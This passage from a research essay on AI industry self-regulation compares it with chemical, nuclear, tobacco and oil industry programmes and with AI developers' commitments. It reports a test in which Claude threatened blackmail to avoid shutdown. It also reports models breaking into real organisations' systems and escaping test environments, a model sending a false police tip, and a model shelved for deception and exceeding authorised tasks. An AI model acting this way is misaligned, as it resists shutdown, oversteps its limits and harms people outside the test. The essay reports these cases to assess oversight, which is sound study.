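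Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, thought the earlier analysis didn't adequately account for which companies join. The programme may look less effective than it is if its members are the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution, or more effective if they were going to cut it anyway. They therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. That pressure would give Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If plants that become members this way pollute less, the programme is probably the cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

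The final version of the analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier version with fewer plants found a smaller increase, and only under some assumptions. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

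Joining an environmental programme could make a company dirtier, and King and Lenox offer a plausible reason. A member can point to the programme when campaigners complain or something goes wrong, so it faces less pressure and has less reason to keep improving.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then studied accidents and got nearly the opposite result. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, define an accident as one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. In data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

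That estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution influenced whether companies joined but had no direct effect on accidents. The assumption is open to doubt, because a company that refits a plant to satisfy pollution inspectors may also make it safer. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction was worth $180 million a year, around 4–6% of the industry's annual losses from accidents.

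The most likely reason a programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company therefore has good reason to use what it learns from other members about avoiding explosions, but less reason to act on advice about emissions unless someone forces it to. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits what economists would expect.

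### Adding outside auditors

Critics had complained for years that nobody checked what members of Responsible Care reported, and from 2005 the trade association required every member to be certified by a third party. This made the programme an unusually good test of third-party checks, the remedy that the California report favours for AI.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after third-party certification was introduced. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities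 and also found no significant effect.

The result on accidents is less troubling for advocates of auditing than the result on emissions. Serious accidents are rare, so even a fairly large sample can miss a moderate change, and members may already have made the easiest improvements. The emissions result is probably due to the original codes, which required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide how much to pollute. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had a waste-reduction plan even if the plan reduced little waste.

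### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's 33/50 programme had the clear target that Responsible Care lacked. In 1991 the agency wrote to the chief executives of companies that released any of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals, starting with the 600 largest polluters. It asked them to help cut national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or for dropping out later, and none had to set a numerical target of its own. Those that took part got a certificate and some good publicity.

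According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was 1988, three years before the programme began. A company whose releases had already fallen from 100 tonnes to 70 could sign up in 1991 and be most of the way to the 33% goal before doing anything under the programme. Griffiths and colleagues note that later researchers gave this as the main reason participants didn't outperform other companies.

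Some evidence suggests that voluntary programmes can change what companies do. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After accounting for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they found that participation significantly reduced toxic releases. It also lowered companies' current return on investment while raising investors' expectations of long-run profit. The lower return suggests that participants spent substantial sums. Public recognition and the prospect of avoiding liability and the cost of mandatory rules gave companies strong incentives to join.

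Vidovic and Khanna (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (This is Neha Khanna, a different economist.) They studied 2,034 facilities of 197 companies that had all joined the programme, and found no difference in releases between facilities that made their own commitment and those that didn't. This design avoids some problems, because every facility's parent company enjoyed the same good publicity. But it tests the effect of a facility's pledge rather than the company's. If a company kept its promise by cutting releases at a facility that had pledged nothing, that cut would count against the programme in this comparison.

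*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also used data on individual facilities and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect looked weaker in data on whole companies. More detailed analysis therefore doesn't settle whether the programme worked, and the answer depends on which groups researchers compare. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe economists as arguing for and against such programmes "with equal conviction", which fairly describes the work on 33/50.

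Griffiths and colleagues report a more consistent finding about which participants made cuts. Companies that inspectors had visited before the programme were more likely both to join and to reduce their releases as part of it. They also report that industries with high participation later applied for fewer patents, possibly as a side effect of the programme. Companies may have met the target with existing equipment instead of developing something better.

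All these studies use data that companies are legally required to disclose. Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report each facility's releases of certain toxic chemicals, whether or not they join a voluntary programme. King and Lenox point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be impossible for AI, because there is no comparable public record of the risks of each company's models.

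### Other voluntary programmes

The wider record in the United States, as Griffiths and colleagues review it, is about as mixed as the record on 33/50:

- Companies in Climate Wise, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, improved at first, but the difference from other companies vanished after one or two years.
- Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes programme did no better than other resorts in its first five years.
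- Metal finishers in the Strategic Goals Program showed no early advantage but made relatively greater progress later.
- Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, did save energy, although some participants would have changed their lights anyway.
- States with voluntary pollution-prevention programmes saw toxic releases from the average facility fall by 10–15% compared with states without them.

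The Green Lights result is similar to the accident result, because a company that installs better lighting also cuts its own electricity bill. The Department of Energy's climate programmes for power companies are among the failures.

Griffiths and colleagues also ran their own study in Ohio, which regularly ranked among the most polluted states. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join a programme called Tox-Minus and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four joined, along with nine uninvited facilities. Participants chose their own five-year goals, could revise them, and received publicity and technical help. By the second progress report, only 42 of the 53 were still sending in information.

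The economists could separate the effect of joining from the effect of being invited because many invited facilities declined. Being invited was associated with a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the facility joined. Managers who learned that they were on the state's list of its worst polluters may well have expected mandatory cuts to follow, although the recruitment letters contained no such threat. Joining did seem to matter for one group of pollutants, those already subject to the federal Clean Air Act, which participants cut significantly more than non-participants did.

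The Ohio result is somewhat uncertain. The facilities that pollute most in one year often look better later simply because the first year was unusually bad. The comparison with other large polluters reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The largest review, McCarthy and Morling's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), assessed more than 150 voluntary schemes from around the world for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. It counted how many schemes performed poorly but did not estimate their effects. According to McCarthy's *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, over 80% of the schemes did poorly on at least one of three measures of performance, and nearly two-thirds missed most of their targets. RSPB's *Getting the balance right between carrots sticks and belief* lists unambitious targets and low participation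 among the other common faults.

The 80% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a scheme with a 42% chance of doing poorly on each of three unrelated measures would have about an 80% chance of doing poorly on at least one. The missed targets are stronger evidence, but a scheme can miss an ambitious target and still achieve something, and meeting an easy target may not require any change. Measuring what a scheme achieved requires comparing its members with similar companies outside it. The RSPB also had a stake in the result, because it was opposing a British government policy of regulating only as a last resort.

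McCarthy and Morling's review found no compelling evidence that the voluntary schemes that work are cheaper overall than laws, although lower cost is the usual argument for them. According to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food, voluntary schemes mainly shift the expense of monitoring and enforcement from the government to companies.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

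The institute inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room and are hard to fool. These staff have a strong reason to be strict, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against nuclear power everywhere and put even well-run operators out of business. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, which gives operators a financial reason to earn good ones.

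The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute has twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks being shut down as well as embarrassed, and operators can't abolish the body that imposes this penalty, unlike the tobacco companies with their advertising code.

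It also helped that there were even fewer companies than in Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival, and it lost little by sharing what it had learned with other operators.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from the institute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. The operators had also just watched a reactor partly melt down, and the commission was tightening its own rules. Either could have made plants safer without the institute.

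### What separates success from failure

A credible threat of regulation is the best-supported condition for voluntary programmes to change what companies do. Maxwell and colleagues found that it affected toxic releases across the country. Inspections predicted which 33/50 participants made cuts, and the threat of regulation was a significant reason for reductions among the metal finishers. Ohio's polluters responded to an invitation from their regulator. The studies covered different programmes and used different methods, but in both Ohio and metal finishing the threat influenced companies that stayed out as well as those that joined. Some of the apparent effect of a voluntary programme may therefore come from the regulator behind it, and would disappear without that regulator.

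The case for penalties is good but less firm. King and Lenox concluded that a programme may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. They based this largely on the contrast between Responsible Care and the nuclear institute, which differ in many other ways. Responsible Care also seems to have prevented accidents without ever expelling a member. Penalties are probably most needed when a company gains little by keeping its promise, as with routine pollution.

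Several programmes, including those on accidents, efficient lighting and nuclear plants, may have succeeded because companies had their own stake in the result. This is more of a pattern than a finding, because nobody designed a study to test it.

The evidence that independent checking changes what companies do is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that impartial evaluation appears necessary and that more successful programmes often use third parties. Yet Responsible Care brought in third parties, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. Both can be true if checking works only when the rule is specific and a bad result has consequences, as at the nuclear institute. That is a reasonable guess, but the certification studies can't confirm it. Even if checking doesn't change what a company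 does, it can be worth having because outsiders can use it to judge whether to believe the company.

McCarthy and Morling add clear incentives, measurable targets and transparent monitoring to the list. Without a measurable target, nobody can tell whether a company has kept its promise. But a target is not enough. The 33/50 programme had a measurable national target, and economists still disagree about whether it changed anything. The date from which progress is measured also matters, almost as much as the size of the target.

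The claim that voluntary programmes work better when companies are few and compete little is based mostly on theory and on one industry, nuclear power. The theory is sound but limited. A company in a small group has more influence over what happens to the group and can watch the others more easily. Frontier AI developers are also few, but unlike nuclear operators they compete fiercely.

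## Are frontier AI developers more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were?

Some people who commented on the draft of the California report thought its comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries was unfair to AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the objection without naming anyone, because the feedback form had led people to expect privacy. The commenters pointed out that AI companies publish safety reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They said the companies also issue safety frameworks, arrange red-teaming, develop standards for documenting models, and release some models with open weights, which anyone can download. They concluded that AI companies are "more cooperative and proactive in safety compliance" than companies in the other two industries.

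Several groups published their submissions but argued for other things. AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked for more support for open models and questioned the need for new rules. The App Association (2025) thought the draft might pay too much attention to training data, and Fathom wanted independent bodies to certify developers. Transparency Coalition's *California's AI Working Group Report is good* disagreed with the unnamed commenters, writing that the draft "correctly draws analogies" between AI and industries such as tobacco and energy.

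Anthropic came closest to making the argument in public. It wrote in its response to the draft that many of the recommendations already reflected practices that it and many other frontier companies followed. But unlike the commenters, it argued that governments should require more transparency, because no law required a company to have a safety policy or publish its tests, "and therefore not all companies do".

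Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought up tobacco himself in a November 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. He contrasted talking openly about AI's dangers with the conduct of cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet about them.

A company can cooperate in at least four ways: admitting a risk, publishing the evidence for it, letting outsiders check, and giving something up to reduce it. It can do some of these without the others. BP, for example, admitted the risk of climate change in 1997 but still plans to sell more oil.

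### Admitting the risk

AI developers differ most clearly from tobacco companies in what they admit. The Frank Statement of 1954 told smokers that cigarettes were not injurious to health, whereas executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed and had a product to advertise, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

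The industry isn't unanimous. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical".

An admission is better evidence of good faith if it hurts the company's business, and this one seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The company gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses, around 300,000 of which use its Claude models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings had worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate customers and investors. Smokers who learn that cigarettes cause cancer have a reason to stop buying them, but a bank that learns that a future model might help someone build a weapon has no such reason to stop using the current one, and may even take the warning as a sign that the current model is very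 good.

Some critics go further and suspect the warnings are a tactic. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring legislators into regulating open models out of existence. That would be regulatory capture, where public rules come to serve the interests of an industry or of some companies in it. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can already verify some of what Anthropic describes, while the rest depends on the future.

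The admissions may also change as the companies' circumstances do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had toned down his prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and that Altman had similarly softened his message, as their companies prepared to go public. These statements were about jobs rather than catastrophes, and both men may simply have changed their minds.

### Publishing bad results

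AI developers have also published bad test results about their own products, which is harder than admitting a general danger. In a May 2025 safety report, Anthropic disclosed that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that the model had also complied with dangerous requests, such as requests for help planning a terrorist attack, and that Anthropic said it had fixed this problem.

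CBS News describes one such blackmail test, in which researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that Claude was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude wrote to him, threatening to tell the board about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown within five minutes. Anthropic found that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. It reported that Claude no longer did so after changes to the model.

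No tobacco company is known to have done anything like this in the 1950s. Reynolds left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished. If it had behaved like Anthropic, it would have published those findings when it launched a new brand, along with test results for its rivals' cigarettes.

The blackmail took place in an invented company and hurt nobody. Developers faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when there were real victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions in six of them, according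 to TechSpot. The company also encouraged other developers to search their records. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic was slower to disclose another incident. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say Anthropic AI submitted a "false homicide tip"* reports on a tip that one of its models sent to the city's police in July 2026. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The delay was far shorter than the decades for which tobacco companies kept their research private. It also arose partly because Anthropic hadn't noticed the tip, though that didn't help the people affected. Prompt disclosure depends on how closely a company monitors its models as well as on its willingness to publish.

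These examples come mostly from one company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies, scoring them on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025). It then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The index's researchers changed some of the indicators between editions, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. The index also covers much more than safety, including where a company gets its training data. Even so, the gap between IBM and xAI is far too large to be explained by the scoring, so any statement about how cooperative AI companies are as a group is rather unreliable.

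The reports companies do publish are also hard to compare. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that developers use different methods to test for the same danger, and that a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" gives an outside scientist little to examine. Most information comes out when a company releases a major model, but companies increasingly make small updates that don't get a system card. If a developer updates a model ten times and each update raises some dangerous ability by 3%, that ability ends up 34% higher than in the version the system card describes, even though no single update seemed worth a new report.

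### Letting outsiders in

Some developers have given outsiders a kind of access that tobacco companies gave only under court order. In early 2026 a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Anthropic provided internal information and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's own report on sabotage risk. METR did a similar review of OpenAI's internal monitoring and published the gaps it found in October.

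After the break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The scientists funded by the tobacco companies' research committee had no right to look through the companies' files.

The companies still decide which outsiders get access, for how long and to what. Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks and continues only if both sides want it to. METR's investigation of the behaviour of OpenAI's agents was originally planned as two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited METR back twice after the first set of data proved too limited. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic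 touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A government spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers.

Evaluators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be careful about what they publish. METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies, so this doesn't seem to have silenced it. But a company that disliked a review could decline to arrange another, and the public might never learn why. Researchers without an invitation have fewer options. Other commenters on the California draft complained about barriers to evaluators' access to models, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test them.

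Open weights reduce this dependence, because anyone with enough computing power can study the model without asking. Scientists in the 1950s could likewise buy cigarettes in a shop and test them in a laboratory. By that standard, a developer that keeps its weights private gives independent scientists less access to its product than the tobacco companies did. Developers have good safety reasons to keep weights private, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The commenters were therefore wrong to treat open weights as straightforward evidence of a commitment to safety. Open weights also don't reveal what the company found in its own tests.

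### Giving something up

The best example of restraint is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tobacco industry's record has no equivalent. Philip Morris offered to stop doing business if its product was harmful, but it never stopped.

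OpenAI gave up a launch and some weeks of sales when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not a line of business, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, and customers don't want to pay for a model with those problems. Responsible Care likewise seems to have worked for accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, but not for pollution. A tougher test for OpenAI would be a model that customers want but that endangers only people who don't use it.

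There is also evidence that restraint has weakened under pressure. Anthropic amended a core safety principle in 2026 as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more on safety than other companies.

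Two Anthropic researchers have publicly resigned over such matters. Mrinank Sharma wrote in February 2026 that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In September Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly in pursuing a technology that could become too powerful to control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and neither resignation shows that Anthropic hid a particular risk. But both men had seen how the company makes decisions, and what Sharma described fits Amodei's own account.

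The commenters were right about the leading AI developers in several respects. OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted more, published more damaging evidence and given outsiders more access than any large tobacco company did voluntarily. There is much less evidence of them holding back when it costs them money, though their record is still better than the tobacco companies'. Oil is a closer comparison, because BP also admitted the risk, published targets and accepted some costs.

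### Comparing the industries at the same age

Comparing AI developers today with everything tobacco companies did over half a century is also a little misleading. AI developers made their first White House commitments in July 2023, a little under three and a half years ago. By the spring of 1957, the same amount of time had passed since the tobacco companies issued the Frank Statement.

An outsider in 1957 could reasonably have seen the tobacco industry as cooperative. The companies had accepted responsibility for people's health, were funding research and had promised to publish any discovery of a cancer-causing agent. Most of the evidence that this cooperation was hollow, such as a 1956 memo by the Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman, became public decades later.

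AI developers compare well even with tobacco companies at a similar stage. In 1957 the tobacco companies were still denying the danger, and an attentive outsider could have noticed that they offered only promises of openness, whereas AI developers have already published unfavourable findings. This makes it less likely that today's openness repeats the Frank Statement, but it is weaker evidence that the openness will last.

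Exxon's history is more worrying on that point because the company did cooperate at first. Its scientists published climate research with academics, but by 1988 it was planning to emphasise uncertainty in public. BP first backed away substantially from its promise to cut oil and gas output after two and a half years, which is about how long it has been since AI developers made their safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

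The Center for Democracy & Technology gives a reason to expect similar pressure on AI developers. As models improve, they earn more, so delaying a launch for a safety report costs more. They also become more dangerous, so the report is more likely to contain something embarrassing. A company that published everything about a weak model in 2023 hasn't yet shown that it would do the same with a model worth billions of dollars. The argument isn't conclusive, since Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 were more damaging than those it made when its models were weaker.

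Lasting cooperation should therefore look different from an early phase. A company that means to keep cooperating would publish bad results about a model it badly needs to sell, and delay the launch if the results called for it. It would also keep publishing after a competitor stopped. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had issued safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so one company's example can lead others to follow. But the power companies' Climate Challenge shows that companies that follow may only want to share the good reputation.

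The most useful sign of cooperation is whether a company has made it difficult for its own managers to stop cooperating. BP's directors could drop its output target, but they could not drop its duty to report on the Paris goals, because shareholders had written that duty into the company's constitution. Anthropic's eight-week agreement with METR is weak by that standard, however generous its terms, because Anthropic can decline to extend it. Selling shares to the public will also test both Anthropic and OpenAI, because investors will be able to compare them with rivals that have promised less, as investors did with BP.

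### Does a cooperative company still need checking?

Even if a developer stays honest for good, outsiders would still have reason to check its work, because honest companies make mistakes. Anthropic volunteered its July disclosure of the break-ins, for example, but its September assessment contradicted the explanation it had given, as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out. Anthropic now judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and continuing the task. It deserves credit for correcting itself, but for several weeks the public had a sincere but partly wrong explanation of a serious incident, and only people who worked for the company had the full records.

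In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI ran a mathematics test on OpenAI's o3-mini model and got a substantially different result from OpenAI's own. Results can differ without anyone cheating, because small choices about how to run a test can change the score. For this reason, the Center for Democracy & Technology, which cites the case, wants developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their assessments.

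A rough calculation shows how much honesty alone can achieve. Suppose 90% of developers are honest, and that an honest developer's tests miss a real danger 20% of the time. The other 10% of developers always report that their model is safe. If a model is in fact dangerous, the chance that its developer reports it as safe is:

0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 100% = 28%

If every developer were honest, the chance that the danger goes unreported would fall only from 28% to 20%. If the dishonest developers remained but an independent tester, who also misses 20% of dangers, repeated every test, it would fall to 20% of 28%, or 5.6%. The real gain would be smaller, because outside testers often use similar methods and would miss some of the same dangers. Because most of the failures in this example come from honest mistakes, even an industry that had proved its good character would benefit from independent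 checks.

A rule also has to cover the companies that cooperate least. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, but xAI scored 14. A dangerous model from a secretive developer would do just as much harm no matter what its competitors had published.

Checks on a cooperative company can be cheaper and less frequent, because an inspector who can talk freely to its staff learns faster than one who has to fight for every document. In 2025, Anthropic asked for "light-touch" transparency rules. Such rules are reasonable for a company that already publishes its results but much less so for one that doesn't, and regulators can tell which kind of company they are dealing with only if they have the power to inspect it.

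## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

On average, the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments have published evidence of keeping about half of what they promised. Most of the large developers have also written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. But at least four of them have since weakened their promises to stop if they can't make a model safe.

### Scoring the White House commitments

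*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It covers all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the White House's wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for a question if what it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

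The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. The power companies' Climate Challenge had a similar gap between early and late joiners. But some of the later AI signatories hardly build models, so a few of the commitments made little sense for them.

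Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That figure is inflated because many companies got the points without making any audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. The next-lowest average that Wang and colleagues highlight was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

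Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, or that their red-teaming covered all the risks the White House had listed.

A score of zero may mean that a company didn't disclose what it did rather than that it broke a promise. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it didn't want to reveal its defenses to thieves. Nondisclosure probably explains much of the security result, since developers have their own reasons to protect models that are expensive to train. It explains the low score on bounties less well, because companies have to publicize a bounty to get reports.

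A point doesn't prove much either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the first signatories were testing their models before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making such commitments, companies should report what they have done about each one.

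### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and some did so only in the week of the summit. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six signatories had missed the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

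xAI's framework was still marked as a draft. xAI could fairly claim that it had published something, and a critic could fairly reply that a draft doesn't bind anyone.

Hardly anything changed after the deadline. In December 2025 METR counted the same twelve companies. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026, two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promises in 2024 but warned that governments would need to back them with formal regulation.

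### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven experts from universities and nonprofits then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

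No company got more than a C+. The table sets the grades beside the two earlier records for the companies that signed at Seoul.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, March 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D- |
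| xAI | Did not sign | Draft | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

Alibaba Cloud got a D- and DeepSeek an F. Neither has published a framework, but neither was among the companies that promised one in Seoul.

A company can therefore get a bad grade without breaking a promise. The institute grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and on whether they answered the institute's own survey. The companies hadn't promised to do either. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful. Its evidence predates the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, as well as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

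The index is more useful for its details than for its grades. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI had also disclosed that its staff used a model widely for some time before external testing finished. This probably didn't break the White House commitment on red-teaming, which covered only public releases, but a model can be stolen or cause damage before its release.

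### OpenAI's exception for rivals

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this rule with one requiring models with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. OpenAI also wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

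OpenAI described this as a response to shifts among leading developers and set conditions for it. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and each further model with weak safeguards adds one percentage point. Five more developers could each conclude that their own model adds little risk, but together they would double the total to 10%.

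Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out the exception. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later noticed similar conditions in other developers' frameworks. The institute argues that these conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can use another's lax standards to justify its own.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The old version had set a critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk in other ways, such as by restricting political campaigning with its tools. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

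The same revision made one requirement stricter by adding Safeguards Reports, in which OpenAI explains how it designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal group of safety leaders reviews these reports before a release, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

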